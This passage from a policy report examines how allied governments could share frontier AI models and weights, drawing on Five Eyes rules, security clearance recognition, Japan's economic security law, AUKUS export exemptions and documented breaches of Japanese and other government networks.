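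Britain's National Cyber Security Centre had already learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels, according to *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research* (Martin, 2026). The centre's chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, told journalists on 3 December that the discovery was new and valid. He would not name the algorithms, and he referred questions about who made the discovery and why the details were secret to the NSA. *Britain says AI advances pose encryption threat* (The News International, 2026) reports that the prime minister's office agreed with the American assessment.

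This is close to how UKUSA partners have handled secrets since 1946. The United States passed on a finding, Britain publicly confirmed that it existed, and the originator kept control of the details. Whitehouse's confidence that the finding was valid suggests Britain received enough information to judge it, though the agency may have relied on the NSA's word.

Martin's article concerns only Britain, which leaves open whether Washington also briefed Canada, Australia and New Zealand, or non-members such as Japan and Germany. Governments that were not briefed could still follow the public advice and move to the new encryption. But a government that knew which algorithms were weak could replace the most exposed systems first and look for ways to read other countries' messages.

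Ma (2026) reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI speed up plans for new security to 2027* that both companies are restricting access to the research. So what an ally knew depended on a company deciding to tell Washington and Washington deciding to tell the ally. Britain received a finding, but there is no sign that it received the model that produced it or the means to look for more.

### Weights are more like codebreaking machines than reports

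The rules of 1945 and 1946 treated intelligence, methods and machines differently, and each has a rough equivalent in AI.

| What the partners had | Their duty to share it | Closest equivalent in AI |
|---|---|---|
| Intercepts and finished reports | Supply routinely, without request | Test results, warnings and flaws that a model has found |
| Codebreaking methods | Share, but may withhold after notifying the partner | Research know-how |
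| Machines and other tools | Explain fully, and try to supply copies on request | Model weights |

Advocates of a "Five Eyes for AI" who want members to hold the same models are asking for more than the original partners promised. The British and Americans guaranteed each other a supply of results, but made a weaker promise about the machines that produced them.

The handling rules also depend on governments being able to divide a secret. Under the NSA regulations, officials could split intelligence into smaller categories in wartime, so that front-line units could receive some of it without endangering the most important sources. Nobody can divide a model's weights this way, because part of the file is useless alone and the complete file contains every ability the model has, including those the partner did not need. A developer could train a weaker or more specialised version for an ally,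 but the ally would not have the frontier model. Governments can, however, divide access to the model's answers by deciding who may use it and for which tasks.

A model is easier to share than intelligence in one respect. If a commander acts on a decoded message, the enemy may realise that its code has been broken and change it, and every partner then loses the source. The 1946 regulations therefore required the military to disguise such actions, for example by first sending a reconnaissance flight that the enemy would notice, and did not allow it to risk a source for a brief tactical advantage. Using a model does not usually put its weights at risk, apart from the danger of distillation, so thousands of officials could use a shared model where the old rules would have allowed only a few to see a report.

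A bigger difference is that governments produce signals intelligence and can promise it to one another, while frontier models belong to companies. The 1946 regulations barred both governments from passing intelligence to anyone who might use it for commercial gain, which would include every AI developer. The negotiators did foresee that a government receiving a machine from the other might have to pay royalties to the inventor, even if the supplying government used the machine for free. The 1961 agreement, which protects trade secrets, also has an annex on contractors that by default excludes firms owned or controlled by a third country. That rule could matter for AI companies with foreign investors.

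Another of the 1946 appendices covers information the agencies had obtained from elsewhere. If it bore directly on foreign communications, the two sides were to exchange it fully. They could share anything else at their discretion, but only if whoever had supplied it did not object. A weakness in encryption arguably belongs under the first rule, even when a company finds it. A general-purpose model fits better under the second, which would give its developer a veto. The current rules are secret and may differ, but any new agreement would also have to settle what must be shared and what a supplier can block.

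Sharing AI models would also make allies' dependence on the United States more one-sided than sharing intelligence does. Small members of Five Eyes can contribute intelligence because of their location. A listening station in New Zealand can pick up signals that one in Virginia cannot, but a data centre in New Zealand has no such advantage in training a model. Allies would have to contribute something else, such as money, parts of the chip supply chain, or skill in testing, which Britain provides for American models. Otherwise, they would have little to withhold when they disagreed with Washington.

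### Widening the group or copying its rules

The main argument for a wider group is that other allies face the same threat. Japan and Germany rely on much the same encryption as the five members, and a flaw that an AI model finds in common software endangers them all. Japan and Germany also have engineers and industries that New Zealand and Canada cannot match. The history of Five Eyes gives some support for expansion, since New Zealand joined with little to contribute and became useful later. The Dominions' in-between status is a precedent for admitting countries in stages, with access to only some material at first.

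Other countries have shown interest in Five Eyes without getting in. After Snowden revealed American spying on Germany, German officials raised the idea of an agreement not to spy on each other. The BBC suggests that one obstacle was that members were expected to help produce intelligence as well as receive it. Officials also thought Japan was unlikely to join, though they expected closer cooperation. Membership did not protect Britain from pressure over Huawei, when Washington warned that it might limit intelligence sharing.

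A larger group is also harder to run. Five members form 10 pairs, and nine would form 36. Each pair has its own habits, liaison staff and list of things it does not share. If one member's information ended up in a joint product, that member could block the product's release to anyone else, so decisions about a widely used model could stall. Foreign spies would also have more people to recruit.

Copying some of the Five Eyes rules without enlarging the group looks more promising. Allies could agree to share the results of safety and security tests by default and divide the testing among their institutes. The old rule on withheld methods would be especially useful. A government that kept a dangerous finding secret would have to tell its partners that it had one and roughly why the finding mattered. Partners could then ask for more information or prepare for the worst case.

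Other rules would work badly for AI models. Governments have interpreted originator control as a ban on showing shared material to their own oversight bodies without the supplier's consent. Privacy International argues that this can cripple independent oversight, and suggests an exception that would let overseers in both countries review the material. Without such an exception, a parliament could pay for an AI system and not be allowed to see its test results.

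Britain and the United States also built trust before they agreed on the rules. Their codebreakers had worked together against common enemies for five years before the two countries signed the 1946 agreement. According to NSA records, the two sides revised its appendices in 1948 and still planned to integrate their work only gradually. A new group could likewise start with test results, whose loss would do limited damage, and consider hosted copies once its members had a record of keeping secrets. But if that also took five years, the models they had first hoped to share would be long out of date.

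## Can one government trust another's security clearances?

In a joint AI project, engineers from several countries would work on the same secret files, and no government could vet all the engineers itself. Each would have to rely on the others' security clearances. Allies already have treaties for this, but the treaties assume that a government has classified the information and can vet the people who need it. Those assumptions fit AI developers poorly, because the developers keep their own secrets and hire from all over the world.

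### What vetting involves

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Security Screening* (2025) lists the checks for each clearance level. For Secret, officials verify the person's identity, qualifications and background over the past ten years, run credit and criminal record checks, and get an assessment from the Canadian Security Intelligence Service. Top Secret adds an internet search, wider police checks, an interview or questionnaire, and a review of foreign travel, passports, assets and military service. Some intelligence and security posts require Enhanced Top Secret, which adds a polygraph test.

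Since January 2025, Canada has granted its two highest levels of security clearance only to citizens. Non-citizens who already held one may keep it until it expires, for at most five years.

Britain has five main levels of security vetting, the highest of which is Developed Vetting (DV), according to UK Security Vetting's *United Kingdom Security Vetting*. The UK government's *DV guidance pack for applicants* says some people need DV to see classified material from another country. Time spent abroad can complicate vetting. The Welsh Parliament (Senedd), whose staff go through national vetting, asks applicants whether they have lived in Britain for three years. A shorter stay does not automatically rule someone out, but the checks must still produce enough information for a decision, according to the Senedd's *Do I need to meet any specific eligibility criteria to apply?* (2020).

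| Country | Who decides on Top Secret access | Nationality | Polygraph | Renewal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | The sponsoring agency | Citizens | At some intelligence agencies | Continuous checks, formerly every five years |
| Britain | Mostly UK Security Vetting | Depends on the post | Not a standard check | Every seven years |
| Canada | The department | Citizens | Enhanced Top Secret only | Every five years |
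| Australia | Mostly a central vetting agency | Citizens, with rare waivers | Not a standard check | Every seven years |
| Japan | The head of the ministry or agency | Normally citizens | Not a standard check | Every five years |

In Germany, the responsible ministry or agency decides whether to grant a clearance after the domestic intelligence service runs its checks, which for the highest level also cover the applicant's partner. In South Korea, agency heads grant access after a background check under the National Intelligence Service.

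No vetting system can guarantee that a cleared person will stay loyal. UK Security Vetting describes vetting as a snapshot and expects managers to keep watching for changes afterwards. Jeffrey Delisle, the Canadian officer who sold allied secrets to Russia, had passed his country's vetting. An ally that relies on another government's clearance therefore also relies on years of supervision it cannot observe.

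Partners can push one another towards stricter checks. The Government of Canada's *Is your security clearance up to date?* (2026) told defence staff that more of them might have to take a polygraph, partly to meet international security agreements.

### How recognition works

Governments normally clear only their own nationals, and a person who needs a foreign secret gets it through their own government, according to a briefing by Japan's Cabinet Office. So when Japan recognises a Canadian clearance, it accepts Canada's judgement that the person is trustworthy rather than vetting them again.

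An information security agreement between Canada and Japan took effect on 15 January 2026 (Government of Canada, 2026). It matches the two countries' classification levels so that each side knows how to protect what it receives. Canada's Top Secret and Secret each have a Japanese equivalent, and Canada's Confidential corresponds to two Japanese categories, one of them new.

Matching classification levels becomes harder with more partners. The Cabinet Office's comparison, based on information from 2023, shows that Britain abolished its Confidential level in 2014 and France did so in 2021, while the United States, Germany and Canada kept theirs. Britain could protect a partner's Confidential file as Secret, which would require more vetting, or treat it as merely sensitive, which the partner might not accept.

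Before Canada gives a Japanese official a classified file, it must get an assurance from the Japanese authorities that the official has the right clearance and needs the information. If the official wants to see the file in Canada, Japan sends a request through government channels and Canada decides. The agreement gives neither side a right to read the other's vetting files. Security staff may visit each other's sites to discuss procedures, but only if both governments consent.

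The receiving government must protect shared material as carefully as its own, investigate any loss and report the result, but only as far as its national law allows. The two governments can settle disputes only by talking. If one loses confidence in the other's vetting, it can do little except share less material.

The agreement leaves it free to do so at any time, and it can also set written limits on who may see a particular file. For example, the American marking NOFORN ("no foreign nationals") bars even a Canadian with the highest clearance that Washington recognises from reading a file that carries it.

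Some of these rules would be awkward to apply to AI models. The recipient must limit copies to the number it needs for official purposes, but a data centre copies weights onto many machines in normal use. A contractor must also mark anything it produces from classified material as classified. A Japanese company that trained a shared model further on Canadian secrets would therefore have to mark the new weights as classified, and perhaps many of the model's answers.

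### Japan's law on economic secrets

Japanese companies had complained that they were losing business because they lacked clearances. In the Cabinet Office's briefing, one company says that a foreign company asked for its help but would not share enough sensitive information for the work to get far. Another complaint was that companies needed a clearance even to attend the bidders' meeting for a foreign government's space contracts.

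Ogi (2024), a researcher at a Japanese policy institute, points out that Japan already had a clearance system, contrary to a common belief. A 2013 law protected state secrets in defence, diplomacy, counter-espionage and counterterrorism, and allowed approved contractors to handle them. But the law firm Anderson Mori & Tomotsune (2024) explains that the law covered only highly sensitive information and left out the level that other countries call Confidential.

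Japan's parliament filled part of this gap in May 2024 with a law on "critical economic security information", which took effect a year later. Japanese Law Translation's *Act on the Protection and the Utilization of Critical Economic Security Information* (2024) covers non-public information about essential public services and the supply chains of critical products, including computer programs, if its disclosure would threaten national security. The information can be about plans to protect these services and supply chains, their weaknesses or related new technology, or it can come from foreign governments. Asia Business Daily's *"Only Those Who Pass Evaluation"... Japan Implements Economic Security Information Handler Evaluation System* includes semiconductors and AI among the sectors concerned.

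The law applies to both officials and company employees. Investigators look into seven matters:

- links to espionage or sabotage
- criminal and disciplinary records
- past mishandling of information
- drug use
- mental disorders
- drinking
- finances

Japan's security clearance check includes the past and present nationalities of the person's close relatives, certain in-laws and anyone else in the household. The check requires the person's consent, but if an employee refuses, the government tells the employer. Kyodo's *Japan launches economic security clearance system amid privacy woes* reports criticism that this invades people's privacy. The clearance lasts ten years, and anyone who leaks the information it gives access to faces up to five years in prison, according to Japanese Law Translation's *Summary of the Act on the Protection and Utilization*.

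A ministry may give such information to a company that has suitable facilities and signs a contract on how it will protect the information. When a ministry commissions research from a company, it can also classify the results before they exist, if the company agrees. This power might cover the weights of an AI model that a company trained under a government contract, if they counted as information about essential services or supply chains. The law does not appear to cover a model that a company trained for itself.

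Japan's new system cleared only 18 officials between 16 May and 31 December 2025, according to the Cabinet Office's first annual report on the law (2026). Seventeen worked for the Cabinet Office and one for the transport ministry. Jiji Press' *Japan Clears 18 Officials to Handle Economic Security Info* (2026) adds that 11 agencies had requested checks on 217 people, including 68 at the nuclear regulator and 58 at the economy ministry. Three people refused consent and two withdrew it.

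The figure of 18 understates how many officials could handle the information. According to the Cabinet Office's summary, agency heads could assign uncleared staff to this work until 14 May 2026. Officials whom the same agency had cleared under the 2013 law could also do it for five years after that clearance.

By the end of 2025 the government had not approved any company to receive the information and had cleared no company employees. One of the experts whose comments accompany the annual report wanted the government to find out why. Companies might not know about the scheme or might not want to pay for the safeguards, or ministries might have little they wanted to share. Another expert worried that different ministries would hold companies to different standards. When the law was still being planned, Ogi doubted that it would meet the needs its supporters described, and little in its first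 months suggested otherwise.

Canada has accepted Japan's new category as equivalent to its own Confidential, the lowest of its three classified levels. The recognition is valuable, but governments would probably want to protect frontier model weights at a higher level, under Japan's older secrecy law. Japan's information security agreements with the United States, Britain and Australia predate the new category, so those countries would have to accept it through a later arrangement.

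There is also some sign that foreign governments accept the law in practice. By the end of 2025, ministries had classified 20 items under it, one of which contained information on quantum technology that foreign governments had supplied to the foreign ministry. But recognition of a clearance covers only the people who hold it and does not make the networks they use more secure.

### The slow opening of American arms exports

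In September 2021, Australia, Britain and the United States announced AUKUS, a defence pact meant to help them share submarines and advanced military technology. All three belong to Five Eyes and have recognised one another's clearances for decades. Even so, companies often needed a State Department export licence to send American military technology to Australian or British partners.

Treaties that took effect in 2012 and 2013 had already exempted some transfers to approved users in the two countries. The treaties now cover fewer goods because the United States later moved some items to a different set of export rules, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Arms Transfer Restrictions and AUKUS Cooperation*.

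Congress provided for a broader exemption in its defence act for 2024. The State Department proposed a rule on 1 May 2024 and created the exemption that August (Federal Register, 2024). The final version took effect on 30 December 2025, more than four years after the three countries announced the pact.

The AUKUS exemption removes the need for a licence when both parties are authorised users in Australia, Britain or the United States. Hogan Lovells' *US Department of State issues final rule implementing AUKUS exemptions* reports that more than 700 Australian and British organisations are on the list of authorised users. That number does not measure how much technology has moved under the exemption.

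Technologies on an exclusion list still need licences. The State Department estimated that about 18% of licence requests for the two countries would fall under this list, according to PolicyRisk, a regulatory tracking service. The law firm DLA Piper (2026) notes that the final rule did not open the list to a broader range of goods.

The exemption also does not cover sales that the American government makes directly to other governments. A senior State Department official testified in 2023 that these made up the "vast majority" of defence trade with Australia. The Congressional Research Service (2026) reports that in January 2026 the department was still not changing how it handled these sales.

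According to FR Tracker's copy of the final rule, the State Department added a section on giving classified military items to Australians and Britons who also hold another citizenship. A second citizenship can raise a separate legal question under American export rules, even when an ally has vetted the person.

The exemption covers military goods and services, so it would not allow general sharing of frontier models. It also leaves out Japan, Germany and South Korea. If removing some licences among three long-standing intelligence partners took this long, a larger group should expect to spend years on similar rules for AI. The partners might move faster if they wrote rules for one project instead of rewriting a whole export system.

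### A Canadian engineer at a Japanese data centre

Suppose Canada and Japan jointly hold a model's weights in a data centre that a Japanese company runs. They have classified the weights at the lowest level, as Confidential in Canada and critical economic security information in Japan. A Canadian citizen born in South Korea works for a Canadian company and needs to visit the site to repair the software that runs the model.

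The engineer would need a Secret clearance, which also covers Confidential material. Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Security clearance request process* explains that the employer's security officer makes the first checks and submits the request. The Canadian Commercial Corporation's *How do I get security clearances for my employees?* estimates that processing takes between 7 and 120 business days. The engineer would then need these approvals:

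| Approval | Who can refuse | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Both governments agree that the task requires access | Either government | No fixed time |
| The employer checks the engineer and requests a clearance | The employer, or the engineer by withholding consent | Depends on the employer |
| Canada grants a Secret clearance | The Canadian government | 7 to 120 business days, then valid for ten years |
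| Japan approves the company that runs the data centre | The Japanese ministry that supplies the information | No company had approval by the end of 2025 |
| Canada sends a visit request and Japan accepts it | Either government | The agreement sets no deadline |
| The data centre lets the engineer use the system | The site's security managers | Depends on the site |

If the model contained American technology or secrets, Washington might also have to agree. South Korea would have no say unless the project also used South Korean secrets, which Seoul might share with Japan under a separate pact, GSOMIA.

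Being born in South Korea would not disqualify the engineer, even from a Top Secret clearance, because the Canadian rule concerns citizenship. It could mean more work for the investigators, since records in another country usually take longer to check. The Government of Canada's *How to complete the Security clearance form (TBS/SCT 330-60E)* includes a section for people who were born abroad or hold a second citizenship, and others on foreign jobs, travel and assets.

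At the slow end, the Canadian clearance alone would take about 24 weeks, and open models might well catch up with the one in the data centre in that time. A project could avoid much of this delay by clearing staff before it needed them, but it could not do this for a specialist hired in an emergency.

The engineer's Canadian clearance may be enough to visit the Japanese company but not to work for it. Anyone who handles this information for a Japanese company needs a Japanese assessment, and the law exempts ministers and similar officials but does not mention holders of foreign clearances. The engineer would probably have to go through vetting again and answer questions about the nationality of parents and siblings in South Korea.

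### Why AI developers fit these systems badly

Frontier developers' weights and methods are usually not classified, so the developers decide which employees may see them without needing government approval.

A government would gain little by classifying the copy it receives if the developer kept the same file under looser rules. Staff at an allied data centre would need clearances while uncleared staff at the developer's headquarters worked with identical weights, so a spy would target the headquarters instead. Classifying the original as well would close this gap, but every employee who worked with the weights would then need a clearance, and the developer could hardly keep selling the model commercially without special rules for its public version.

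Many employees of frontier AI developers could not get a security clearance, because these companies recruit around the world. A researcher who moved to Canada last year, for example, cannot hold a Top Secret clearance there, however trustworthy they are. Export rules can restrict foreign employees even when nothing is classified. A developer could split its staff into cleared and uncleared teams, but they would need separate systems, and the cleared team might lack the people who best understood the model.

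Recognition agreements can leave some room for people from third countries. The Canada–Japan agreement limits when secrets can be released to them, but makes an exception for contractor staff who have a clearance and need the information. If Japan cleared a South Korean citizen working for a Japanese contractor, the agreement would not require separate approval from Canada, so the obstacle would be getting the Japanese clearance.

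The company itself may also have to pass a check. According to the Cabinet Office's briefing, the United States, Britain, Germany and France all look at foreign investment and management before they clear a company to hold secrets. British defence contracts require at least half of the directors to be British nationals who live in Britain. The American form includes questions about foreigners who own 5% or more of the shares and about foreign board members. A company that answers yes may still be cleared if the government accepts safeguards that limit the foreigners' influence. But AI developers raise money from investors in many countries, and a new investor could prompt another review after the company had passed.

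A small cleared team like the one OpenAI planned for Los Alamos may be enough for a finished model. Joint training would be much harder to staff, because the partners would need cleared people in every part of the work, from preparing the data to testing the model.

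## What happens when an ally's networks are weak? The case of Japan

Vetting staff does not protect a secret if a foreign intelligence service already has access to the network that stores it. American officials concluded in 2020 that Chinese hackers had gained such access in Japan, and they spent about a year warning Tokyo before the two governments agreed on a remedy.

### The breach of the defence networks

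The Washington Post revealed the case on 7 August 2023, citing about a dozen unnamed current and former American and Japanese officials, according to Radio Free Asia's *Tokyo downplays US report of Chinese military hack on Japan*. The officials said China's military hackers had gained deep and lasting access to Japan's classified defence networks and had looked for plans, capabilities and assessments of military weaknesses.

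According to a summary of the Post's report by the Japanese news agency Jiji, carried by Arab News, the NSA discovered the intrusion in autumn 2020. Its director, Paul Nakasone, flew to Tokyo with Matthew Pottinger, a White House deputy national security adviser. They briefed the defence minister, who was worried enough to arrange for them to warn the prime minister directly.

After the change of president in January 2021, the new American defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, indicated that Washington might slow the sharing of data for advanced military operations unless Japan secured its networks. That autumn the Americans found new evidence of how serious the breach was and saw that Japan had made little progress in closing it. Anne Neuberger, the deputy national security adviser for cyber, went to Tokyo in November. The Japan Times (2023) reported that the hackers kept their access through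 2021.

In the South China Morning Post's *US warned Japan that China was hacking its defence networks, officials say*, a former intelligence official explained the delay. Japan wanted proof of the intrusion, but such intelligence is sometimes too sensitive to share in detail. Japan was also reluctant to let the Americans into its networks. The two sides agreed on how to proceed only after Neuberger's visit.

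Japan's chief government spokesman, Hirokazu Matsuno, and its defence minister, Yasukazu Hamada, both said they had not confirmed any leak of classified information through a cyberattack, which is not a denial that hackers got in. Neither government has published a list of what the hackers took, so the public account relies on unnamed officials.

In a year, an intruder could copy a one-terabyte file of model weights at a steady 32 kilobytes a second, a flow so small that it might go unnoticed on a busy network. Limiting how fast data can leave would therefore protect the weights only if the host also caught intruders quickly.

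### Other leaks between 2002 and 2023

In summer 2020 the United States also told Japan that China was reading cables between the foreign ministry and its embassy in Beijing. Asia Business Daily's *"Breached by Japan's Diplomatic Network in China"* attributes this to the Yomiuri Shimbun, a Japanese newspaper. A government source confirmed to reporters that classified cables had leaked, according to The Japan Times (2024), but their contents are not public. The ministry sends such cables over a separate network with special encryption, and governments would rely on similar precautions to protect a hosted copy of a model. Nakasone's trip to Tokyo appears in accounts of both breaches, so they may have been part of one campaign.

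Japan's own cybersecurity centre found signs of an intrusion in its email system on 13 June 2023. On 4 August, it said that some emails it had sent or received since October 2022 might have leaked. It blamed a device flaw previously unknown to the manufacturer and noted similar cases abroad. Martin, in *Japan’s cybersecurity agency breached by suspected Chinese hackers*, cites a Financial Times report that three people familiar with the case suspected Chinese state-backed hackers. The centre said the intruders had reached only its email, and China denied involvement.

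In October 2023, an outside organisation alerted the Japan Aerospace Exploration Agency (JAXA) to a breach of its systems. JAXA (2024) concluded that the attackers had probably exploited a publicly known flaw in a VPN device. They stole account details and used them to enter the agency's Microsoft 365 service, where they obtained personal information and information about work with outside partners. JAXA keeps sensitive data on rockets and satellite operations in other systems. ABC News' *Japan links hacker MirrorFace to dozens of cyberattacks targeting security, tech data* reports that Japanese police later linked the attack to a group that had also used VPN flaws against semiconductor and communications organisations.

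In the oldest case, which involved no hacking, a Japanese naval officer copied secret data about Aegis, an American system for tracking and destroying missiles and aircraft, onto a compact disc in August 2002 and mailed it to an instructor at a naval school. The instructor reportedly made copies that circulated among dozens of students and teachers, according to Taipei Times (2007). Police found the data by chance in early 2007 while investigating the immigration status of a sailor's wife, Stars and Stripes reported. In October 2008 a court gave the officer a suspended prison sentence of two and a half years, although the data had not left the navy, according to The Japan Times (2008).

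Of these five organisations or services, only the cybersecurity centre discovered its own breach. The Americans found two of the other breaches, an outside organisation alerted JAXA, and the police found the Aegis data by chance more than four years after the officer copied it.

### Why weak networks make a supplier hold back

A government that sends a secret abroad usually cannot see how well the recipient guards it. Japan had good reason to keep American investigators out, because anyone searching its networks for Chinese hackers could also have read Japanese secrets. According to Arab News, the Post reported that Japan's government knew the United States spied on its partners. A supplier also cannot recall secrets that leak, so its main control is choosing what to send.

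Warning the ally is also risky. To prove that hackers were in Japan's networks, the NSA might have had to reveal how it watched the hackers, or that it was watching Japan. Neuberger did not tell the Japanese explicitly how Washington knew. But without proof, Japanese officials had to decide whether to spend money and disrupt important systems on a foreign agency's word. If they had received proof and discussed it over the hacked networks, the hackers might have read it and changed their methods.

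A supplier can avoid this problem by quietly sending less. The ally then loses information without learning that it has intruders to remove.

A company that supplied a copy of a model hosted on an ally's network would be less able than the NSA to detect intruders and warn the ally. It could monitor its own software for signs of intrusion, unless the copy was behind an air gap, but it would probably depend on its government to notice a spy elsewhere in the network. The government might then refuse to let the company warn the ally.

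### What the United States is known to have withheld

American officials have said little in public about limits on sharing with Japan. Austin's warning was private and conditional, and Washington has not confirmed it. When a journalist asked about it, the Pentagon spokeswoman Sabrina Singh would not discuss private conversations but said the department felt confident in sharing intelligence with Japan, according to Rev's *Pentagon Holds Press Briefing Amidst Niger Coup Transcript* (2023). When the journalist then asked whether Japan's defences were good enough for any type of advanced military intelligence, Singh said Japan should speak for its own capabilities.

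The clearest documented limit on US sharing with Japan came after the Aegis leak, when the United States temporarily stopped shipping parts for a radar upgrade on the Japanese destroyer Kongō (Hughes and Ogi, 2026).

At the time, Japan also wanted to buy the American F-22 stealth fighter, but the United States banned its export to all foreign buyers. Congressional Research Service (2007) traces the ban to the spending law for fiscal 1998, several years before the officer copied the disc. World Politics Review's *F-22 Export Ban, Collective Security Test U.S.-Japan Defense Ties* reported that the United States was "said to be wary" of lifting the ban because of the leak.

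Much of the remaining evidence is prediction. The South China Morning Post's *Japan risks losing trust of US, other allies* reports that an American official told the Yomiuri in February 2024 that Japan's improvements were "too little, too late". It also quotes Ryo Hinata-Yamaguchi, a Tokyo academic, who expected allies to be uncomfortable sharing sensitive data with Japan. Neither identified anything that Washington had refused to send.

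Meanwhile, some very sensitive cooperation continued. Japanese companies assemble and maintain F-35 fighters, whose technology the United States strictly controls, and Hughes and Ogi know of no reported leak of classified information from this work. At Yokota Air Base near Tokyo, American and Japanese staff jointly analyse intelligence from surveillance missions, and in 2024 Australia said it would send people to join them. The public evidence shows American pressure and one temporary stoppage but no general cut in sharing, though a secret reduction would be hard to detect.

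### Japan's reforms

Japan began by adding staff and money. Its armed forces launched a cyber defence command in March 2022. The defence plan published that December aimed for 4,000 cyber-trained military personnel by fiscal 2027 and 20,000 people in cyber-related units, according to Hughes and Ogi. Radio Free Asia reports that the government also planned to spend $7 billion on network security over five years. After the American warnings, Japan inspected and strengthened systems at five organisations that handle secrets, including the foreign and defence ministries, and told Washington how the work was going.

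Japan's constitution protects the privacy of communications, which long made politicians reluctant to let the state monitor private networks or break into computers to stop an attack. In May 2025 parliament passed laws on what Japan calls active cyber defence. A new National Cybersecurity Office replaced the centre that had lost its emails.

TV Asahi (2026) reported that since 1 October 2026, Japan's police and armed forces have been able to enter and disable an attacker's servers before an attack causes damage. Operators of critical infrastructure must now report serious incidents to the government. But according to Recorded Future's *Japan Adopts Proactive Cyber Defense Strategy* (2026), the power to collect and act on communications data, which should help officials spot attacks early, does not take effect until 23 November 2027.

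Hughes and Ogi think the division of work could slow Japan's response. The new office watches for attacks on private networks, the police take the lead in stopping them, and the armed forces can join only after a police request and an order from the prime minister.

In May 2026 Japan's parliament passed a law to create a council under the prime minister and a National Intelligence Bureau, which will coordinate intelligence work across ministries. Critics fear that parliament will have too little oversight of both, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Japan's Evolving Defense Policy and the U.S.-Japan Alliance* (2026). Japan also reportedly plans to create a foreign intelligence agency. In July The Sunday Times (2026) said that an anti-espionage law might well pass if the governing party could reassure the public about privacy.

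Most of these laws concern attackers, reporting and coordination. A government deciding whether to place model weights in Japan would care at least as much about routine work at the site, such as installing updates, monitoring staff accounts and checking that networks meant to be separate are not connected. New powers to disable a server abroad are not evidence that anyone is doing this work.

### Is Japan's security improving?

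Hughes and Ogi argue that Japan's information security has often been better than its critics assumed. Since 2022, for example, the defence ministry's cybersecurity rules for contractors have included the requirements of the American standard NIST SP 800-171. But most of their evidence consists of laws, standards and new organisations, which are better evidence of effort than of results. They also say that protection for defence contractors, infrastructure operators and public research agencies is long overdue for attention. A joint AI project would probably depend on such companies and agencies.

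The news since then has been discouraging. *Japan Network Breach Puts 246,000 People at Risk* (Abdullahi, 2026) reported in September 2026 that a flaw in a shared government network might have exposed personal information about 246,000 workers across 23 organisations. In October the National Cybersecurity Office was still reminding ministries about strong passwords and up-to-date protection, according to *Japan warns for increased vigilance against rising cyberattacks* (Hürriyet Daily News).

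On 6 November, Japan announced an emergency cybersecurity package after intruders got into systems at dozens of companies and government agencies (SecurityWeek, *Japan Announces Emergency Cybersecurity Package Following a Wave of Attacks*, 2026). Prime Minister Sanae Takaichi said the package would strengthen defences and investigations, support victims and limit the spread of damage (CNA, *Japan launches emergency cybersecurity package after wave of attacks*, 2026).

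These breaches do not prove that Japan's defences are getting worse. The number of known breaches also rises when attackers become more active or defenders get better at detecting intrusions, and the new duty to report incidents will probably raise it further. A leak of staff data from an administrative network is weak evidence about the security of classified networks.

It would be better evidence of progress if Japan discovered intrusions faster and discovered more of them itself. In one small example, JAXA detected several more intrusions in 2024 after improving its monitoring. Some of them used previously unknown flaws, and JAXA reported that no information had leaked. Japan has published nothing comparable about its classified defence networks.

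### Breaches in the United States and South Korea

American networks have had failures on a similar scale. In 2015 the US government disclosed that hackers had stolen background investigation records on 21.5 million people, including applicants for security clearances. While the NSA was warning Tokyo in late 2020, Russian intelligence was inside American government networks, which it had entered through a tampered SolarWinds software update. FireEye, a private security company, discovered the operation. Neuberger, who later went to Tokyo to press Japan about its defences, said the hackers had compromised nine federal agencies and about 100 companies.

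In 2023 hackers based in China got into email accounts at about 25 organisations, including the accounts of the American commerce secretary and the American ambassador to China. Radio Free Asia reports that they had access for about a month before the breach was discovered. In November 2024 American agencies said that hackers linked to China had broken into several telecommunications companies. The hackers stole customers' call records and copied some information connected with court-ordered surveillance.

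In July 2026, South Korea disclosed a breach at its foreign ministry's diplomatic academy. An unidentified attacker had used an unknown software flaw and weak security settings to take control of a server. The academy did not notice for as long as nine months, according to Financial News' *The Foreign Ministry's Affiliated Agency Didn't Know It Had Been Hacked* (2026).

A long undetected breach therefore does not show that Japan is uniquely careless. But a Japanese breach has different consequences from an American one, because the United States can use the threat of sharing less as leverage, and Japan would suffer most if it did the same. No ally publicly threatened to share less with the United States after American breaches.

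### Can allies measure one another's security?

Security specialists use "maturity" to mean how reliably an organisation follows good practice, as opposed to having good rules on paper. International rankings measure it poorly. The International Telecommunication Union's index for 2020 largely counts laws, agencies and training programmes. It ranked Japan seventh in the world and gave the United States a perfect score, although foreign hackers were inside government networks in both countries that year.

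The legal standard doesn't help much either, because it provides no test that Japan or the United States could clearly fail. The information security agreement they signed in August 2007 requires "substantially equivalent" protection for each other's secrets. Hughes and Ogi call the phrase flexible, since it let Japan use its own mix of laws, internal orders and contract clauses.

NIST SP 800-171 is more exact. The version the Pentagon uses for its contractors has 110 requirements, and an assessor can check each one. However, it covers sensitive but unclassified information, and a site could meet every requirement and still fail to detect a skilled intruder.

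Allies could instead hire testers to attack the site, but a few failed attacks are only weak evidence that it is secure. If each attempt independently has a chance p of succeeding, the probability that n attempts all fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p were 26%, ten attempts would all fail about 5% of the time, so ten failures show with 95% confidence only that p is below about 26%. Showing with the same confidence that p is below 2% would take about 150 attempts, all of them failures. Even then, a state's best hackers might succeed where the testers had failed.

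An audit would be more useful if it looked for specific failures, starting with those that have already happened:

| What the auditors would test | The case behind it |
|---|---|
| How long defenders take to notice a tester inside the network | Hackers reportedly stayed in the defence networks for about a year |
| How quickly the site fixes a newly published flaw | JAXA's attackers probably used a flaw that was already public |
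| What a tester can reach with one stolen account | JAXA's attackers went on to its Microsoft 365 service |
| Whether a separate network has hidden links to others | China reportedly read cables from a separate diplomatic network |
| Whether staff can copy a large dummy file onto a disc or drive | An officer took Aegis data on a compact disc |
| What the host does after a warning without proof | Japan wanted evidence that the NSA might not have been able to share |

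The last test needs an agreement in advance. The partners could decide, for example, that a warning from any member's intelligence service obliges the host to take the model offline for a few days while its own investigators search the system. The host would not need to know the source, and a false alarm would cause only a short interruption.

Auditors would need the kind of access that Japan reportedly refused in 2020 and 2021. A host might accept them more easily if they examined only the data centre that held the model and the networks connected to it, and if the team included the host's own officials and experts from a third ally. The auditors would have to return regularly, because the next software update can make a good result outdated. They would also have to inspect the developer's systems, since an ally that contributed money, data or research would have its own secrets at risk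 there.

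## How easily can an intelligence pact break? Japan and South Korea in 2019

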